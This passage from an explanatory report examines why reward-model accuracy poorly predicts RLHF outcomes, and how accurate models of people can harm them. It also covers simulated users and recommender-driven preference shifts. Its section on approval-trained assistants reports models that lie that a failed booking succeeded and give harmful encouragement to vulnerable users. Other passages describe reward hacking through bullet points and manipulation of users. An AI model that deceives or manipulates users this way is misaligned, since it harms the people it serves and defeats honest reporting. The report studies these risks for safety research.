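Fast early improvement also matters less in long training runs. Some imperfect reward models initially improved the assistant faster than the true reward did, but the assistant's true reward leveled off sooner and could later fall. High variance alone doesn't ensure the best assistants either. In a test of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and other models produced better assistants.

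### Benchmark scores and trained assistants

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better assistants than highly accurate ones. The experiments used small language models from the T5 family on a question-answering data set, and other reward models judged the results. Those judges were hardly more accurate than the best reward models used in training. For factuality, the judge was right 78% of the time and the best reward model 77%. For relevance, the figures were 70% and 69%. The judges' own errors could therefore have produced the reported result. The reward models also differed in how long they had been trained, so accuracy was not the only thing that varied.

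*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weaker version of the problem. More accurate reward models generally led to better results, but results varied widely at similar accuracy. The relationship was stronger for best-of-N sampling than for reinforcement learning. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had the public vote on the answers of trained assistants. Among top reward models, they found that higher scores on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, correlated with worse performance by the trained assistant.

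Malik and colleagues helped explain the difference between the two methods. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the results of choosing the best of 16 answers. They then used 17 reward models to train assistants by reinforcement learning, and the table shows five of these. The two result columns use different sets of tasks. The untrained assistant scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

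| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a different language model | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Same model family as the assistant, high score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Same family, trained on different prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Same family, middling score | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same family, very low score | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

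The reward model with the highest benchmark score selected the best answers, but training with it barely improved the assistant. Nine reward models with matching prompts came from the same model family as the assistant. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, yet the assistants trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. As with the driving forecasters, accuracy was useful for identifying bad models but not for ranking the good ones.

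*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on each of four assistants, again with a reward model as the ground truth. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the assistant's improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. These results support the claim that accuracy is a weak guide for reinforcement learning, but not the claim that moderate accuracy is best.

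Shang and colleagues also proved that some reward model errors speed up training. Suppose an assistant gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% and bad ones 69%. Their true scores are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average score is −0.44. By the formula above, the mediocre answer's weight grows at 0.37 and the excellent one's at 0.014, so the assistant soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time and then improves very slowly. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the excellent answer's weight grows at 0.020 while the mediocre one's shrinks.

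They therefore adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the assistant's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better, but the correlation still never reached 0.4.

The reasons behind a correct choice can matter too. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write an explanation before choosing an answer. The models' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. An assistant trained with the first kept improving, while an assistant trained with the second got much worse even as its reward rose. On one benchmark, the second reward model gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the first. In the paper's example, a reward model compares replies to someone whose presentation went badly and correctly chooses the sympathetic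 one, but only because that reply has bullet points. An assistant could then raise its reward by adding bullet points to everything. The comparison covers only two reward models, which also differ in size and training, and another AI model judged whether their reasons were sound.

Better prediction did help in *CleanRM* (2026), which corrects wrong labels in preference data. Every correction method tested led to a safer assistant than training on the uncorrected labels. On one safety test, two existing methods raised the score of an assistant with 8 billion parameters from 0.665 to 0.705 and 0.727, and the paper's new method scored higher than both.

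### Accuracy on the assistant's own answers

One reply to these findings is that the benchmarks should test reward models on answers the assistant actually writes. The results of Razin and Malik and their colleagues fit this. *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, also reports that its scores correlate much more strongly than those of other benchmarks with results from both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

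But the assistant's answers change during optimization. In the example of the invented sources, reward model A is 98% accurate on the assistant's answers before any selection. Its accuracy falls to 22% on pairs of answers that it has selected from groups of 100, excluding pairs in which both answers cite an invented source. A developer who measured accuracy only at the start would miss this drop.

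*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured the accuracy of two reward models throughout training, on all 25,600 answers that the assistant wrote to questions with known solutions. The more accurate one had a mean squared error of 0.077, compared with 0.106 for the other. Its average reward never exceeded the share of correct answers, so there was no sign of over-optimization in 100 training steps. But in 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, all eight were right or all eight were wrong. The assistant could learn little from those groups with either reward model, however accurate, because the answers did not differ in quality.

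Shang and colleagues tested part of the reply by giving more weight to pairs of answers that the assistant was likely to write. This did not consistently improve predictions of which reward model would work best. The result is evidence against the reply, but it is not decisive, because the answers came from a fixed data set and the weighting was based on the assistant before training.

Developers can also update the reward model as the assistant changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) does this using the assistant's new answers and the reward model's own scores for them. Without new human choices, though, such a method may be unable to detect when people dislike something the reward model scores highly.

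### Training with simulated users

An assistant's replies in a conversation also depend on what the user says. Simulated users are usually language models instructed to act like users. They tend to be cooperative and write clear, well-organized messages, whereas real users leave things out, rephrase confusingly and get frustrated.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant against different simulators and kept everything else the same. Three simulators were role-playing language models. The fourth was the same language model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with AI assistants. Other language models scored the conversations to provide the reward.

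The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original on WildBench, a test based on real conversations. The last two columns give average scores from 0 to 100 in conversations with two of the simulators.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against the original | Score with basic role-play | Score with simulator trained on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
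| Basic role-play | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-play with varied personalities | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Trained on real messages | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, story or personal statement with two assistants side by side. Participants chose the better response at each turn, for at least five turns. They preferred the assistant trained with the most human-like simulator to the original in 58% of choices (95% interval 54% to 62%), and to the one trained with basic role-play in 57%. They preferred the role-play assistant to the original in 51% of choices, which is no clear improvement.

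The more human-like simulator was also better at ranking assistants. Basic role-play gave nearly equal scores to the two trained assistants that people compared, 88.5 and 88.7. The simulator trained on real messages scored them 72.9 and 82.5, which matched people's preference. But it put the assistant trained with role-play 12 points above the original, although people saw no clear difference. The language models that gave these scores also provided the training reward, which may explain the exaggerated gap.

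Making the simulator larger helped only when it had been trained on real users' messages. Having a larger language model role-play the user brought no significant gain. When the simulator trained on real messages grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the assistant's win rate against the original rose from 68% to 75%. The larger simulators also predicted real users' messages more accurately, so accuracy and usefulness improved together, unlike in the highway and handover simulations.

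WildBench may favor the simulator trained on real messages, because both draw on WildChat users. The study with people avoids this problem, but it covered only writing tasks and did not include the better role-play simulators. Suh and colleagues also trained only one assistant per simulator, so the intervals don't include chance differences between training runs. Real messages are both more varied and more human, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two properties. The Overcooked studies have the same problem.

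*SimulatorArena* (2025) tested simulated users as substitutes for human evaluators, using 909 conversations in which people got math tutoring or help with a document. When the simulators had profiles of users' backgrounds and writing styles, their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings on both tasks. The benchmark then used the best simulators to compare 18 assistants. Simulators with this level of agreement are useful for finding large differences between assistants, but they may misrank assistants of similar quality.

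*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that simulators trained on human data are harder to adapt to new kinds of users or assistants than simulators that follow instructions. For example, a developer who wants to know how an assistant handles an impatient beginner can tell an instruction-following simulator to act like one.

A simulator can also become outdated. The simulator that Suh and colleagues used in training had learned from people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. When they tested the trained assistants with a second simulator, fitted to conversations from a different period with different assistants, the assistant trained on real messages still scored highest, at 82.8 against 76.8 for the runner-up. But they warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant's behavior changes, which becomes harder if the assistant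 learns to steer its users.

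## When better prediction works against the person predicted

A model can predict people accurately, serve its operator's objective, and still lead to choices that are bad for those people. One reason is that people don't always do what they want, so a system that predicts their behavior well may offer them more of what they regret. Another is that an operator who can predict how people will respond can use the predictions to influence them.

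### Behavior and preferences

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner keeps a few small bags of Doritos in the house as a compromise between wanting them and wanting to eat fewer. Because the owner eats whatever Doritos are there, the pantry starts ordering large bags, and then more of them. Its predictions are right, but the owner ends up eating more Doritos than they want to.

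An inversion problem, as the paper calls it, arises when a system's purpose depends on a mental state that behavioral data doesn't record, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgment. The designer then has to infer the mental state from the behavior. A submarine's crew similarly uses physics to infer distance from the time a sonar echo takes to return. The designer needs psychology, such as a theory of how self-control or habit affects what people do. More data improves predictions of behavior but doesn't provide that theory.

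Systems that imitate experts have the same problem. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A model trained to predict their diagnoses learns those errors, and reproducing them raises its accuracy score. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no such system that accounts for fatigue. If the records included how long each radiologist had been working, a developer could use the model to predict what a rested radiologist would conclude.

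The paper also describes an audit of Facebook that two of its authors helped conduct. Facebook's News Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. For white users in the United States, it ranked posts by Black friends lower, and for Black users it did the reverse. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content, yet users who were asked valued both groups' posts about equally.

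Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately, did not show this pattern. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Both results support the explanation that the feed learned from quick, automatic choices. But the two Facebook features differ in other ways, and people may not admit to a bias in a survey.

### A worked example: ranking posts by clicks

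Suppose a feed can show a user either an angry argument or a guide to repairing a bicycle. Users open the argument 60% of the time and the guide 30%. On reflection, they value each argument they opened at −1 and each guide at +2. Two models predict the chance of a click on each post, and the feed shows the post with the higher prediction.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of opening the argument | 0.60 | 0.40 |
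| Predicted chance of opening the guide | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.031 |
| Post that the feed shows | Argument | Guide |
| Clicks per 100 showings | 60 | 30 |
| Operator's regret, in clicks | 0 | 30 |
| Value to users per 100 showings | −60 | 60 |
| Users' regret, in units of value | 120 | 0 |

Model A is perfectly accurate and has no regret by the operator's measure, but it leads to the worse choice for users. Collecting more data about users would move model B's predictions toward A's and so make the feed worse for them.

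Users lose because the feed treats a click as a benefit. If the feed multiplied each predicted click by its value to the user, model A would give −0.60 for the argument and 0.60 for the guide, and the feed would show the guide. Accurate click predictions would then help users, but the operator would first have to find out what each click is worth to them.

### Finding out what people want

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a small sample of users and applying the answers to similar people and posts. A survey might show, for example, that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week while teenage athletes mind less. The pantry could then apply this pattern to owners who were never surveyed.

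*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young American adults to design news feeds for imagined people based on those people's stated values. It concludes that ranking by stated preferences, as a complement to ranking by engagement, could improve feeds and satisfaction. But stated preferences are also imperfect evidence of what people want, and Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can measure true preferences.

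Designers can also compare different kinds of behavior. Clicking on a post is usually more automatic than reading it to the end or commenting on it. If people often click on a type of post but rarely finish it, their clicks may be poor evidence of what they value. Giving more weight to deliberate behavior helps, but even comments can be partly automatic, so designers need a theory to estimate what people would choose if they deliberated fully.

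Suppose psychologists rate clicks at 0.8 and comments at 0.4 on a scale of automaticity, where 0 is fully deliberate. Users favor posts from friends of their own race by 12 percentage points when they click and by 6 points when they comment. If the gap shrinks in a straight line as automaticity falls, it disappears at 0. If it halves with every step of 0.4, 3 points remain at 0. How much the feed should correct therefore depends on which theory is chosen, and the data fit both equally well.

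A partial correction can still be useful. Search engines once treated clicks as a sign of a good result, but people also click results near the top because of their position. Eye-tracking studies measured this effect, and engineers used the findings to improve rankings without a full account of what searchers wanted.

### Inferring goals with an imperfect model

Reward inference algorithms try to infer people's goals from their behavior by looking for the goals that would make their actions most probable. To do this, an algorithm must assume how people choose actions given their goals. Designers often assume quantal response, in which people mostly choose well but make random mistakes.

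A wrong assumption can distort the inferred goals even when the system predicts behavior perfectly. Suppose an impatient person repeatedly chooses between a reward worth 1 now and a reward worth 4 that is eight steps away. The person discounts the distant reward by a factor of 0.8 per step, so it counts as 4 × 0.8⁸ = 0.67 at the moment of choice. If the person also makes random mistakes, they choose the distant reward exp(0.67)/(exp(0.67) + exp(1)) = 42% of the time.

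If the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.95, it infers that the distant reward is worth 1.01, because 1.01 × 0.95⁸ is also 0.67. It predicts the 42% exactly but underestimates the reward by three-quarters. Suppose an assistant can fetch either reward immediately, with an extra penalty of 0.5 for the distant one. Using the inferred values, it fetches the reward worth 1 instead of the one worth 4, for a regret of 2.5. Observing the person at other distances would reveal the mistake, because the two discount factors imply different choices there.

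*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how large such distortions can be. Hong and colleagues show that when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, the assumed model can be arbitrarily close to a person's true behavior and the squared error in the inferred goals can still be more than half the largest possible. The case they construct changes only the probabilities of the exact actions in the data. They consider it unlikely in practice because it would require, for example, a driver who is extraordinarily likely to steer at 13.2 degrees but not at 13.3.

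Their positive result sets a limit on the average error:

average of ‖*θ̃* − *θ*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × average KL(true behavior ‖ assumed behavior).

Here *θ* stands for the true goals and *θ̃* for the inferred ones. The KL divergence on the right is an average over the situations the person encounters. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error.

The limit requires that only one set of goals fits the data best, and that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward as the goals vary, at a rate of at least *c*. Under the second condition, an action that becomes less likely as a goal gains importance can't become more likely as the goal gains still more. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Many common biases seem to meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

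The divergence in the formula compares the person's behavior with what the assumed model would predict if it had the person's true goals. In the example of the impatient person, a model with the correct reward of 4 but the wrong discount factor would predict 84% instead of 42%. A developer who doesn't know the person's goals can't measure this error by checking how well the fitted model predicts behavior.

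In simulations with impatient, overconfident or still-learning players, small errors in the assumed model of the player led to small errors in the inferred goals. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and trained a network to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play toward this imitation, the error in the inferred goal fell. The test was favorable because every step moved the model straight toward the observed behavior and the goal was a single number, the position of the landing pad.

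The limit also applies only to the goals, not to decisions based on them. Hong and colleagues note that a small disagreement about goals can lead to a large loss in a new environment.

### Using a model of choice to steer people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a case where a better model of people gives its user more influence over them. The researchers trained a neural network to predict people's choices in simple online tasks. They then trained a second program, by trial and error, to push the network's choices toward a target. Finally, they let the second program set the rewards or the order of events for new participants.

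In one task, 157 participants chose between two squares, and the program had to assign the same number of rewards to each. Participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. In a task that required holding back a response on rare occasions, participants averaged 11.7 errors when the program set the order of events and 9.5 when the order was random. In a game of trust, a program trained to maximize its own earnings earned significantly more than one that made random choices.

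In a test against a network trained on human choices, a program trained on that same network achieved the target choice 76% of the time, compared with 58% for a program trained on a standard learning formula. A more accurate model of people can therefore make them easier to steer, although the researchers ran this comparison only in simulation.

The tasks were artificial and the stakes were a few cents, so the results don't show how easily anyone could steer important decisions. Dezfouli and colleagues also used the same method to make the trust game fairer. When they trained the program to equalize earnings, the gap between the players was smaller than with random choices.

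### Recommenders that change preferences

A recommender influences the people whose behavior it predicts, so it can raise engagement either by finding what they already like or by changing what they like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content is available for them. A system trained to maximize long-term engagement therefore has an incentive to move people toward those preferences.

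They tested this with simulated users whose preferences gradually adapt to what they expect to see. They scored how engaging the chosen items were under the users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They trained some recommenders on the score under current preferences alone and others on the sum of all three.

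| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, all three scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender with the highest engagement had the worst scores on the other two measures. It shifted most users' preferences to one region, where their choices were more predictable. Training the long-term recommender on all three scores prevented most of this, but cut engagement by 30%. For the short-term recommender, the same change raised all three scores.

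Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing preferences would be advantageous, and they note that this won't be true everywhere. Several more recent studies involve real people.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that people with more extreme views engage more actively, so rewarding engagement moves the content they like up the rankings. In its experiment, this raised clicks on extreme content by about 20% among both left- and right-leaning users. Users may have clicked more because the content was nearer the top of the list, so the increase doesn't establish that their views changed.

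*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment on a platform that ran a campaign to promote a social good. The campaign temporarily changed users' behavior, the recommender inferred their tastes from that behavior, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended. The paper also suggests that platforms could deliberately use such campaigns to discover preferences that users hadn't yet shown.

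### Assistants trained on users' approval

Developers can train an AI assistant on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of its answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly retrained it on the users' feedback.

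In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip but the tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool's output, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behavior when users approved of that. Similar behavior appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

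Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognize them from details about their character and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. A calculation shows why predicting who will approve can cause targeted harm. Suppose users respond as follows.

| | Chance of approving good advice | Chance of approving harmful encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users (98%) | 80% | 10% |
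| Vulnerable users (2%) | 20% | 90% |

An assistant that can't tell vulnerable users from the others gets the most approval, 78.8% on average, by giving everyone good advice. If it can tell them apart, it can raise that average to 80.2% by giving only the vulnerable users harmful encouragement. With these numbers, harmful encouragement earns more approval whenever the assistant's predicted probability that a user is vulnerable is above 50%. If its predictions never exceed 50%, it gets the most approval by giving everyone good advice.

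Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behavior by adding safety data, up to 75% of the training data. This improved the assistant's scores on standard safety tests but had little effect on its behavior in the therapy conversations. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and began subtly discouraging users from making them.

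Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant scored the same after training as before. The experiments used simulated users, whose feedback was sometimes unrealistic. They show what training on approval can produce when some people reward harmful answers, but not how often deployed assistants behave this way.

### Whose decision quality?

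Judging models by decision quality instead of accuracy doesn't protect people if quality is measured by the operator's objective. In the feed example, the model that was worst for users had zero regret measured in clicks. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender that best achieved the operator's objective did worst on the two measures meant to protect users. An average can also hide harm to a few people, as it did with the 2% of vulnerable users.

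Decision-focused learning could make this worse, because training a model for engagement mainly improves the predictions that most affect engagement. If those predictions identify people's temptations or which people are vulnerable, making them more accurate harms those people.

However, the same knowledge can help people. *MindZero* (2026) describes a system that infers users' beliefs and goals from their actions to assist them, which it could not do without a model of them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalized rankings gave consumers substantially more benefit than a standard list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. A ban on accurate recommendations would have left these consumers worse off.

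Operators can include users' welfare in the objective, but only if they have data on it. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that balancing several objectives doesn't solve an inversion problem when none of them measures what people want. Adding time spent reading to clicks, for example, may combine two signs of temptation. Operators may also have little reason to change the objective. Participants in the study of news curation thought engagement measures persist because they suit platforms' incentives, not because they reflect users' values. ARMMAN's use of an engagement measure is less worrying because the program seeks engagement as a means of improving mothers' health.

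Another option is to measure and limit influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing how a person's preferences develop under a system with how they would have developed under a baseline. It caps the shift in any one step and sets a budget for the total. If the cap were 0.02 a week and the budget 0.20, a system that always reached the cap would use up its budget in ten weeks.

The baseline is hard to choose. Using a person's initial preferences would penalize a system for introducing them to a hobby they come to love. Random recommendations avoid this problem, but they also influence people. Measuring the shift also requires an accurate model of how preferences change, because an inaccurate one can make a manipulative system look safer than it is. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a model learned from users' choices still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it gave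 the long-term, engagement-only recommender a score of 1.28 under users' initial preferences when the true score was −0.08.

Users can limit a recommender's influence themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) studies people who ignore some recommendations so that their preferences don't drift too far. Ignoring recommendations protects only those who notice the drift and have the self-control to resist it.

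### Building some systems without models of people

A designer can also withhold information about users from the assistant. Williams and colleagues point out that an assistant usually knows nothing about the paid reviewer who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor manipulation to that person. In the earlier calculation, an assistant with no information about individual users would give everyone good advice. But it would also be less able to adapt its help to a person's needs.

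AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued more broadly for building some AI systems without models of humans, because a system that has learned little about people is less able to deceive or manipulate them. Garrabrant later put more emphasis on oversight. Inspectors might be able to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a system that reasons about people is helping or manipulating them. A rule against any modeling of people would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulation alone.

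This could work for tasks with precise rules or measurable results. A program can learn Go by playing against itself, and AlphaFold predicts protein structures. Even people who doubt the broader proposal may prefer to use advanced AI for physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing, which depend heavily on understanding people.

Building systems that don't predict people has large drawbacks. A car that doesn't predict pedestrians can't drive safely among them, and a health program that can't predict who will respond to a call will waste many of its calls. Language models learn from human writing, so to keep them from predicting people, developers would have to give up much of their training data or find a way to remove what it reveals about people.

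Avoiding models of people can also remove a source of safety. When people judge how a system reached its answer as well as the answer, the system learns something about them from their feedback. Without that feedback, it may find methods that people can't understand or check. The protection gained by avoiding these models also might not last, because a very capable system with goals of its own might start learning about people if it found that useful.
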